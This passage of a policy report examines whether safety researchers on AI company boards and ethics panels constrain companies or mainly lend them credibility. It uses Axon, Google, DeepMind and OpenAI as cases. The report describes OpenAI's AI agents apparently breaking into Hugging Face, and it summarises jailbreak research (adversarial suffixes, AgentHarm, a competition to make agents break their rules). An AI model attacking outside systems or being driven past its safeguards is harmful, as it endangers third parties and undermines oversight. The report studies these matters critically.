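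Nine of the 12 members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined knowing Axon could reject their advice, and that it had done so before, but that this time it had also bypassed its commitment to consult them. Eight members had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had apparently been open to it.

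The resignations led Axon to pause the project within a day, which the board's vote had not done. Smith said he had wanted to start a conversation and now had a deeper appreciation of the issues, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. It probably helped that so many members left together, and that Axon had no finished drone to sell and no customers waiting for one. Axon had also disclosed in its own announcement, which Police Magazine carried, that most of the board opposed the earlier idea, so readers could see that the company was overriding its experts.

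Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. The following year, The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reported that the company had been expected to reintroduce the plan at a conference, where Smith announced partnerships with drone makers. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. As of its 2022–2023 annual report, Axon had not shipped a Taser drone.

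By resigning, the nine also gave up their early view of Axon's plans, which they had considered one of the main benefits of the job. Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council led by one of its executive vice presidents. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the new council, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website. Axon (2026) still cited the council, which it calls independent, when it announced a body camera with much more AI processing power in October.

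### Google's nine-day council

Google's council never gave any advice. Google presented it as a complement to the company's internal system for applying its AI principles (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). The eight members were to meet four times in 2019 and publish a report at the end of the year, according to The Internet of All Things. Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) described their job as providing recommendations on subjects such as face recognition.

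Google (2019) wanted a diverse set of perspectives on its AI ethics council and included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees objected to her appointment because of her comments about transgender people and immigration. By 1 April almost a thousand Google staff, academics and others had signed a protest letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). One member, the privacy scholar Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and would end.

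Nobody can tell from this whether the council would have influenced Google, but its end shows that a company's staff can be more powerful than its outside experts, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. Axon's board also faced complaints about its membership, and most of the civil liberties advocates Axon invited had refused to join. The board's members kept working and recruited more people, perhaps because the objections came from outside the company.

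### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind set up its health business in February 2016 and gave its reviewers much more freedom. The business's first product, Streams, was an app that alerted hospital staff when blood tests suggested kidney damage. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the nine reviewers, who included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote that he had known none of the reviewers beforehand and had wanted people who would "yell at us".

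DeepMind Health's independent reviewers had signed no secrecy agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). They had their own secretariat and £50,000 a year to spend on experts, whom they could hire without DeepMind's approval. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

The reviewers hired a security firm, which found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. A year later, the reviewers reported that DeepMind had dealt with these, though some fixes were still only planned. After their specialists examined how clinicians used Streams, DeepMind added a warning for a lost connection and replaced an ambiguous yes/no button with three choices. The reviewers thought the biggest improvement was in how the company consulted patients, which they had criticised in 2017.

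These changes were modest, but outsiders can check them because the reviewers published their concerns one year and DeepMind's responses the next. Neither OpenAI's SSC nor Anthropic's Trust has published anything comparable.

The reviewers had less effect on the largest controversy, which a journalist and a regulator had mostly dealt with before the panel published its first report. Before the panel existed, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test Streams. *New Scientist* drew attention to the arrangement in April 2016, and after criticism, the two organisations signed a better agreement. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken that law. The reviewers published their report a day later. Their lawyers had concluded that DeepMind was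 only processing the data for the hospital, which remained legally responsible, and the commissioner agreed. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that privacy experts generally approved of the panel's findings but wanted a data protection specialist among its members.

In 2018 the reviewers became a little less independent of DeepMind. They had asked to be paid because the work was taking too much time for volunteers, and DeepMind agreed to give them £6,157 a year each. DeepMind also gained final approval of new appointments and asked for at least five working days' notice before the panel published anything outside its annual report. The reviewers accepted these changes. The notice period seems reasonable, but control over appointments matters more, since a company that dislikes a panel's reports can wait for its members' terms to end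 and choose their replacements.

In June that year, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, ordered DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. The panel recommended finding ways to make DeepMind Health's public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) welcomed the panel's "robust challenges".

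Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the move ended the panel. DeepMind said a panel focused on Britain was unlikely to suit an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Even if so, Google could have kept the panel for its work with British hospitals. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. The reviewers had correctly identified the main risk but could do nothing about it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which had legal powers, expected the measures from its audits to stay in place after the move.

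### Professors on ordinary boards

Professors have long sat on the boards of ordinary companies. In *Professors in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Corporate Governance and Firm Performance* (2015), Bill Francis, Iftekhar Hasan and Qiang Wu studied the companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1998 to 2011. Around 40% had at least one director from academia.

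Companies with academic directors performed better on average. Professors without administrative jobs accounted for this difference, perhaps because deans and university presidents have less time. The companies also made better acquisitions, produced more patents and showed fewer signs of managers adjusting the accounts to make profits look better. They paid their chief executives less, and dismissals of chief executives depended more closely on results. The findings on pay and dismissal are the most relevant to safety seats, because they suggest that professors can help restrain a chief executive as well as advise one.

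But a well-run company that does a lot of research may be more likely to want a professor as a director, and a professor with a reputation to protect may refuse to join a badly run one. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a company's size and industry. A chief executive's willingness to hear criticism is much harder to measure, and it could lead both to a professor's appointment and to good results. Safety seats have the same problem, because a company that appoints a safety researcher may already have been more careful than its rivals.

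Studying directors' sudden deaths helps with part of the problem, since companies don't choose when they happen. Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, found that share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died suddenly. Investors evidently thought these directors had some value and would be hard to replace.

The same test could give exactly the wrong answer about an AI safety director. If the director most willing to delay launches died, investors might expect faster launches and the company's shares might rise. The rise could be bigger if that director had more influence.

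Other measures of company performance are poor measures of public safety too, because they leave out most harm to outsiders. A company could buy other firms wisely, file many patents and keep honest accounts while selling a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals' computers. To measure a safety director's effect, researchers would need records of delayed releases, dangerous faults found before launch and accidents afterwards. Companies publish little of this, and there are too few frontier AI companies for a study like Francis, Hasan and Wu's.

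### How often directors say no

Board minutes show more directly what directors do. For *What do boards really do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 3.3% of the issues they discussed. They asked for more information or an update on 8%, and took an initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things. Counting only votes against management would have missed most of the boards' activity. By Kolter's account, OpenAI's SSC also asked for data more often than delays.

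Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose how each independent director votes, including any dissent. Using votes from 2004 to 2012, Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao compared directors on the same board voting on the same proposal in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016). This deals with much of the selection problem, because a bad company or a bad proposal can't explain why one director objected and another did not.

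Directors who had more to gain from a good reputation, including younger ones, were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later had more success getting outside positions and were less likely to be punished by regulators. Dissent also improved how companies were run, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of it and reacted.

In *Independent directors' dissent on boards*, Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna (2016) found that Chinese directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left the board. Dissent also tended to come in the 60 days before a board member departed. Many directors seem to have kept their objections to themselves while they still had a relationship to protect. The two studies are compatible, since dissent may help a director's career in the long run and still be unpleasant while the person who offered the seat is on the board.

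These studies are a limited guide to AI companies. Many Chinese listed companies have a dominant owner, often the state or a family, and their directors vote mostly on matters such as accounts, appointments and business deals. Directors with doubts about a company's accounts have a good reason to object, because regulators can punish them for approving false ones, but they may face no comparable penalty for approving the release of a risky AI model.

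### What applies to AI safety seats?

The findings on disclosure and appointments probably apply to safety researchers on AI company boards. If dissent works mainly because outsiders react to it, a researcher's dissenting vote has much less effect when it stays private. A researcher is also likely to speak more freely if the chief executive had no say in the appointment.

Axon's board found that its advice had most effect before the company began designing a product, because later changes were too expensive. At a frontier AI company, much of the expense is in training a model. If a committee first examines a model in the final tests before launch, the company has already spent that money and promised the product to customers.

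Axon's secrecy agreement let members speak about a product once it was public, but they had to keep permanently quiet about products that never reached the market. Under that rule, OpenAI's directors could not have publicly discussed the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A similar agreement would suit AI companies if it also let members speak after serious incidents.

The success of Axon's resignations is harder to repeat at an AI company. Nine people left Axon together over an unpopular idea that was years from earning money. An AI company's board usually has one or two safety researchers, and the model they object to may be nearly finished and worth billions of dollars in sales. Management could also more easily present a single resignation as a personal disagreement.

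Stronger bodies may not fail in the way these panels did. Google could end its council by posting a note on a web page, and DeepMind's reviewers had nobody to appeal to when their panel closed. The SSC, by contrast, is backed by OpenAI's agreement with California.

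## Do these seats make companies look safer than they are?

OpenAI has often cited its safety committee when it needed to reassure people, and in August 2024 its assurances overstated the committee's power. But few people, if any, seem to have stopped asking questions as a result. Regulators, journalists and campaigners have pressed OpenAI harder since then, sometimes by asking what the committee did. The main possible exception is October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the committee as part of a deal and did not pursue a stronger remedy that campaigners wanted.

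### The argument

The critics' charge concerns legitimacy, the belief that an organisation deserves the power it has. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People outside a frontier AI company can't check for themselves whether its models are safe.
2. They therefore treat a respected safety researcher's presence as evidence that the company is careful.
3. The company chooses which researcher to appoint.
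4. So the company can gain trust by making an appointment, without changing what it does.

The best supported of these claims is that outsiders lack information. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only the companies can see, including usage logs, safety incident reports and internal test results, and concludes that this makes it nearly impossible to verify safety claims independently. Even a state with legal powers may struggle to get information. Smalley reported California's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts". But outsiders sometimes notice harm once it reaches them. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible.

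There is less evidence that people infer safety from a researcher's presence. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of AI safety and ethics researchers, one participant complained that everyone thinks the AI companies "have the best scientists" and so must know what they are talking about. This is one person's impression of what others think, and it concerns the companies' staff more than their directors.

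Expert reviewers give companies credit for committees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' written safety policies, gives half of its oversight marks for having a board committee that oversees decisions about risk. It gave one company none of these marks because the company's policy mentioned no such committee. That is a fair way to grade a document, but a company could raise its score by creating a committee that never did anything. To test whether the public reasons in the same way, researchers could describe the same AI company to two groups of people, mention a professor on the safety committee to only one group, and compare how safe each group thought the company was.

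OpenAI's board chooses its own members. But a company that wants to gain credibility from an appointment has to choose someone credible, and such people have often embarrassed the industry. OpenAI praised Zico Kolter's team for developing automated ways to get past the safeguards of language models, work that had exposed weaknesses in products like OpenAI's. The worry is that a company can still pick, from several equally credible researchers, the one least likely to oppose a launch, and outsiders won't know who the alternatives were.

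Kolter testified that his committee twice formally requested a delay, which is evidence against the claim that his seat earns OpenAI trust but changes nothing. Even if the committee does some good, people may still trust OpenAI more than the committee's work justifies.

### How OpenAI has used its committee

When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, the company said it was "strengthening" its governance with expertise in AI safety. OpenAI was dealing with another leadership shake-up and needed good news, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024). NDTV's *OpenAI Appoints Veteran AI Safety Professor Zico Kolter To Board* (2024) repeated the point about safety expertise in its headline, though it also mentioned growing scrutiny of OpenAI's safety record.

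At the time, the committee could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman was a member. OpenAI's announcement disclosed both facts, so it did not deceive careful readers. But the phrase "veteran AI safety professor" is easier to remember than the limit on the committee's power.

The OpenAI Foundation described Paul Christiano, its next safety specialist, as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. It said his appointment built on commitments made during the attorneys general's reviews. It did not mention that those commitments required a second director without a seat on OpenAI Group's board, so readers could easily have thought the appointment was voluntary.

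The committee was most valuable to OpenAI during the 2025 restructuring. O'Brien reported that regulators had made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements, and that California's memorandum named only him and Attorney General Rob Bonta. The agreements mostly secured powers the committee already had, so OpenAI obtained the states' consent partly by promising to keep something it had already created. But the committee was only one part of the deal, in which Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions.

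Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. Their precedent, described in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. If a committee led by a credible professor made it easier for Bonta to reject the transfer, the committee greatly benefited OpenAI.

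Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it did. The deal also gave the Foundation a stake worth about $130 billion, and OpenAI promised to stay in California. Bonta had also been talking to Altman directly, and a month before the deal he said he was "encouraged" by their conversation about chatbots and children, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The committee may have been decisive, or just a convenient addition to an agreement both sides already wanted.

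OpenAI cited the committee again after the Hugging Face break-in. Its first statement, on 21 July 2026, promised a review with outside advisers and "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that former OpenAI director Helen Toner, co-founder John Schulman and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research were pressing for more information. An OpenAI spokesperson replied with almost the same sentence about the committee. OpenAI also posted that sentence on X on 25 July, the day Hugging Face's chief executive asked for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026).

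The committee was poorly placed to reassure anyone about this review because it could not credibly supervise an inquiry into its own members. It oversees safety practices across OpenAI, so a thorough review had to cover whether those members had known about the earlier warnings and what they had done.

OpenAI involved outside organizations, and by 29 July it had named the security firm CrowdStrike, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. METR and Redwood published 91 pages of analysis in August, alongside OpenAI's 37-page report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging oversight.

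The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has four headings, on research security, monitoring of models' reasoning, alignment and incident response. None of them mentions the committee. Better incident response might include telling the committee's members sooner, but OpenAI, which had cited the committee's oversight so often in July, could have made that change prominent.

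### Did anyone relax?

Any comfort Bonta took from the committee did not last. In October 2025 he promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and 13 months later he sued the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta called OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and wanted a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the alleged deception included misleading the public about how unsafe OpenAI's products were.

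Fifteen other states demanded more transparency after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida had sued in June 2026, before the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the business and Altman, even though the nonprofit's board had a safety committee.

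Between October 2025 and July 2026, officials who believed that a capable committee was monitoring OpenAI may have felt less need to monitor it themselves. There is no public evidence of this, but officials would have left no record of inspections they never considered.

Journalists treated the committee as important but questioned whether it would work. In a profile of Kolter, O'Brien suggested that he might have one of the most important roles in the industry, but also asked him whether the committee had ever halted a release. O'Brien also quoted Nathan Calvin, who thought the commitments might turn out to be "words on paper". CalMatters quoted people with doubts as soon as the deal was announced. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, said the committee needed more independence. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest"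 in letting the same people sit on both boards.

Much less is known about whether the committee reassured investors. The restructuring made it easier for OpenAI to raise money, and Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected it to pave the way for a public share offering. The committee therefore helped OpenAI's fundraising to the extent that it helped win the states' consent, but that doesn't mean investors felt safer. Some probably saw a committee that could stop a launch as a risk to their money. Campaigners also tried to make investors nervous about the agreement. Teri Olle, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, said in an Economic Security Project press release that the deal would be a potential liability for investors until Bonta revisited it.

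Naming a committee also gave OpenAI's critics something to use against the company. Not For Private Gain could compare OpenAI's conduct with specific promises, and Senator Blumenthal's office could ask when the committee had learned of the breaches. Outsiders can now ask whether particular people approved a particular model, whereas before 2024 they could ask only whether OpenAI was being careful. OpenAI has often declined to answer, but its silence is more conspicuous because it has talked about the committee so much.

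### What research on industry capture has measured

Worries about borrowed credibility are part of a wider literature on industry capture, the bending of research, expert opinion or regulation towards an industry's interests. The strongest evidence comes from medicine, where reviews of drug trials have repeatedly found that company-funded trials tend to favour the company's product, even when the methods are sound. This is partly because companies can choose which results to publish. In AI, researchers have mostly measured who pays whom and have studied the effects of that money much less.

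*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, cigarette companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also set up a research council with distinguished scientists on its advisory board. Much of the research it funded was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported, as proof that the industry had acted responsibly.

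Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received money directly from large technology companies, including OpenAI by their definition. Counting graduate funding and past jobs raised the number to 32.

Those numbers show how common the ties were at four rich universities, but they don't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla could not trace the funding of another 16 ethics researchers. Their figures for all professors working on AI also come to 58%, so the companies do not seem to have singled out the people most likely to criticise them. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not claim that the companies meant to influence research. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced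 the companies to release internal documents, and nothing similar existed for AI in 2020.

Only a few of Abdalla and Abdalla's examples resemble a board seat. Robert Prichard, a dean of law and later president of the University of Toronto, was a director of the tobacco company Imasco. Abdalla and Abdalla worried that his directorship might affect the university's decisions, a danger that debates about AI boards tend to neglect. Kolter runs an academic department, and a junior colleague who wanted to publish an attack on OpenAI might hesitate even if Kolter would welcome it.

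The Partnership on AI is a closer parallel to the legitimacy argument. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among its founders in 2016, and nonprofits and universities joined them. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. This is one disappointed member's judgement, but unlike funding figures, it addresses whether the companies' conduct changed.

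In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) worried less about grants than about academics' dependence on companies. Modern AI needs data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics who want to study it need those companies' goodwill. She compared this with the Cold War, when the American military shaped what researchers studied and punished some who dissented. Her essay argues by analogy and presents no measurements, but its point about access applies well to board seats. A safety researcher who joins a board sees models and test results that no university can provide, and would lose that access by leaving.

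In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argued that technology companies take part in the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing to certify their commitment to ethics. Their main evidence is one audit of hiring software made by the company Pymetrics. Pymetrics paid the university researchers and agreed with them which questions the audit would cover, and four of the audit paper's eight authors were its employees. Young and colleagues also accused Google of trying to censor research critical of its business. They mention a board seat only in a footnote, about an MIT computing dean who was a director of Amazon. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer and colleagues (2022) reported an earlier survey of 60 people from the same conference, in which one respondent feared that companies could adopt ethical work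 in ways that gave their systems "a false sense of legitimacy".

More recently, Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems in products already in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. Commercial interests may explain some of this neglect, but the universities' figure was only 6%, so academics with more freedom made similar choices.

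*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by Big Tech were cited more and that their own citations were more insular. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an opinion article, described an unusual problem in which companies control both the data that scientists need and much of their funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies.

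The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* categorizes the ways companies influence regulations and the officials who write them. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, these include hiring former policymakers, and some officials own shares in companies they regulate. The lab's catalogue is useful, but it doesn't measure how often each method succeeds.

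Most of this literature concerns funding, so applying it to boards is risky. Directors are more constrained than funded professors, because they owe the company loyalty and usually confidentiality, while a professor is formally free to criticise the funder. But directors can also vote against the company's plans, a power that a grant doesn't give a professor.

### Pay, shares and outside businesses

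When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, it did not say what it would pay him, whether he would hold shares or how he would deal with conflicts of interest. Axon and DeepMind, by contrast, publicly disclosed exactly how much their advisers received. American charities have to list directors' pay in their annual tax returns, so some figures for the OpenAI Foundation should become public, though usually long after the year they cover. Those returns would not show how directors handled conflicts of interest.

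According to his biography, Kolter co-founded and advises Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. This matters because founders normally own part of their company, though neither OpenAI's announcement nor the biography mentions a shareholding. Another co-founder, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gave up his stake in 2024 after critics suggested that he could profit from an AI safety bill he supported.

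Gray Swan could bias Kolter in either direction. Stricter safety standards might bring it more business, which would give him a reason to demand more testing than a launch needs. But if OpenAI is or might become a customer, he would have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. He also learns about weaknesses in OpenAI's models that could be useful to a security company. None of this suggests he has acted improperly. OpenAI may well have rules that keep him out of decisions affecting Gray Swan, and it could publish them without revealing secrets.

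The disclosure about Christiano is better on one point, because the OpenAI Foundation announced his recusals in his government job. But the Foundation did not mention his pay or say whether he kept any financial interest in OpenAI from his time as an employee. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, which removes the largest conflict. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and listed American companies must report directors' pay and shareholdings, so these will also be easier to check for Anthropic's directors than for OpenAI's.

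*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, notes that many experts in the field own shares in frontier AI companies. It recommends public registers of conflicts, disclosure of financial and advisory ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. The same rules would suit safety directors. Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to go further by cutting most ties between academics and industry, since disclosure reveals a conflict without removing it. That looks impractical for board seats. They found that nearly every AI ethics professor whose history they could trace had some connection to a large technology company, so a board that excluded them all would have few experts to choose from.

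### A reputation to lose

Defenders of the seats can reply that a company can't easily use a researcher's credibility without the researcher's cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this argument about auditors, whose reputations depend almost entirely on the quality of their assessments. If a model that Kolter's committee approved caused a disaster, people would question his oversight. He can resign beforehand to protect his reputation, so his decision to stay gives outsiders evidence about OpenAI's safety that a press release could not.

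This argument is good when outsiders can eventually see how well the person did the job. An auditor signs a published opinion, which anyone can later compare with what happened. The SSC's members publish nothing comparable, so the public can only guess whether they deserve credit for a safe launch or blame for a bad one.

A director's reputation is also little protection against managers who control the information. Robert Jaedicke, an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school, chaired the audit committee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Few people had more professional standing to lose from an accounting scandal, yet the scandal still happened, and until then his presence had probably made Enron's accounts look more trustworthy.

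Withdrawing credibility is also harder than lending it. When nine members left Axon's ethics board, everyone understood why, because they gave their reasons and the drone was already public. A director who leaves an AI company "to focus on research", and whose duty of confidentiality forbids a fuller explanation, withdraws very little of the credibility they lent. Christiano has said that joining OpenAI's board is not an endorsement of the company, which limits what OpenAI can fairly claim from his name. But it also weakens the defenders' argument, because staying on the board is then not much of an endorsement either.

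American securities rules already deal with part of this problem. When a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must disclose the disagreement and publish any letter the director sends about it. The rule has covered Anthropic's directors since its shares began trading. It does not cover Anthropic's trustees, or anyone on OpenAI's boards while OpenAI remains private, but both companies could promise the same disclosures by contract.

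## Do researchers speak less freely once they hold a seat?

Researchers who take board seats still talk publicly about the dangers of AI, but they say very little about what their own company has done. Confidentiality explains much of this, but it explains less well why Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), seems to have made no public comment on a break-in that OpenAI itself has described at length. Helen Toner did criticise OpenAI in print while she was a director, and Sam Altman rebuked her for it. There is also little sign that safety researchers on the board have protected employees who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

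### Why a director might go quiet

A director's legal duty to keep the company's business private generally continues after they leave the board. The duty protects the company, so the board can authorise a director to speak. It doesn't cover general opinions about AI or facts the company has already published, and a court can order a director to testify.

A director may also keep quiet to stay on good terms with managers, who will probably tell a director less in briefings if they expect to read the director's doubts in the newspaper. Suspecting this can be enough to keep a director quiet, even if nobody makes a threat.

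The director may also gradually come to agree with the company. After a year of briefings from capable, sincere people, decisions that once looked reckless may look reasonable. This may be because the director has learned from test results that outsiders don't see, or because the director hears the company's reasons every month and rarely hears its critics' reasons.

Directors may keep quiet about company secrets for different reasons, and the reason should affect what else they say. A director held back only by confidentiality should still be willing to comment on published facts and rival companies. A director who fears losing access will avoid those subjects too, but may speak up after leaving. A director who has come to share the company's view will have little to criticise even then.

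### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner's research centre at Georgetown published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that are believable because going back on them would hurt the sender. Much of it deals with governments, but one part compares OpenAI with Anthropic.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 with a system card, a long document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner saw this as a costly signal of OpenAI's concern for safety. But they thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it by leading other companies to rush out their own chatbots. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, which the three took as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic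 corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

The following month, The New York Times reported on an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper, which he thought was dangerous for OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic work about how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI.

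Altman had a point, since readers would assume that a director knew things they didn't, and most chief executives would object if a director publicly praised a competitor's restraint. But the paper discussed public product launches, so it doesn't seem to have revealed anything confidential. Toner was also a director of a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity. Whether ChatGPT had started a careless race was relevant to that mission, even if the answer embarrassed the company.

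The dispute then turned to whether Toner should keep her seat. According to the Times, senior OpenAI leaders, including Ilya Sutskever, discussed removing her. Greg Brockman, the company's president and a director, supported her removal, according to *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me'*, a report on his trial testimony. He also wanted Adam D'Angelo to leave the board, or at least stay out of some decisions, because D'Angelo's company Quora had launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. Although D'Angelo did have a conflict of interest, Brockman favoured removing two of the four directors who would soon dismiss Altman.

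Toner's paper probably did not cause Altman's dismissal by itself, since Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year. It mattered more because Altman then allegedly misled another director about whether Tasha McCauley wanted Toner gone. For directors who already doubted his honesty, that was first-hand evidence. It also gave them a reason to hurry, because if an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, the six-member board would have split three to three.

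Toner published criticism of an OpenAI launch while she was on the company's board, but later directors could see what that led to. No OpenAI director since then seems to have published comparable criticism while in office.

### What Toner said after leaving

Toner has said much more about OpenAI's boardroom since she left the board. She did not say publicly until 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, that OpenAI had not warned the board about it. If the public had known this in 2022, regulators and donors might have asked sooner whether the nonprofit was really in control, but Toner would not have known it herself without the board seat.

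Helen Toner also became more critical of companies governing themselves. In a May 2024 essay for The Economist, she and Tasha McCauley wrote that they had joined the board cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's approach, but had since concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make money. Serving on the board may have affected them in other ways, but it did not gradually bring them round to management's point of view.

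A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Toner (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that AI developers had long expected something like it. She called this an open secret and said that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent such an incident. The public had found out only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to tell it. No existing policy on frontier AI would have required either company to alert even the government.

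Toner argued that policymakers pay too much attention to release dates and too little to the models companies use internally. She proposed running the usual pre-release tests on a company's best internal models every three months or so. Later, regulators might place "resident examiners" inside AI companies, as they do in large banks, or require AI companies to report accidents, as companies in other industries must.

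Like Toner's 2023 paper, the article uses OpenAI as an example in a wider argument about policy. It doesn't attack the company's managers or discuss the SSC. Toner seems to have written about policy in much the same way before and after leaving the board. The seat mainly delayed her comments about Altman and the board, much of which she could not properly have disclosed as a director.

### What Kolter says and leaves out

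Kolter was a technical researcher before he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, not a prominent critic of how AI companies behave. In 2023 he co-wrote *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which showed that adding certain strings of characters to a request could make chatbots, including ChatGPT, give harmful answers they would normally refuse to give.

Kolter has continued to publish this kind of research since taking his seat. *AgentHarm* (October 2024), which he co-wrote with many others, tested whether models from OpenAI and other companies would carry out harmful tasks involving several steps. Leading models often complied, even without any special trick to get past their safeguards. Kolter and his colleagues had probably done much of that work before he took the seat. A stronger example is *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in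 which he and others analysed a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

These papers show that a director of OpenAI can help publish research on the weaknesses of leading models. They don't show whether the seat affected his choice of subjects. To find out, someone would have to sort all his papers from before and after August 2024 by topic and by which companies' models they tested, then make the same comparison for similar professors without seats.

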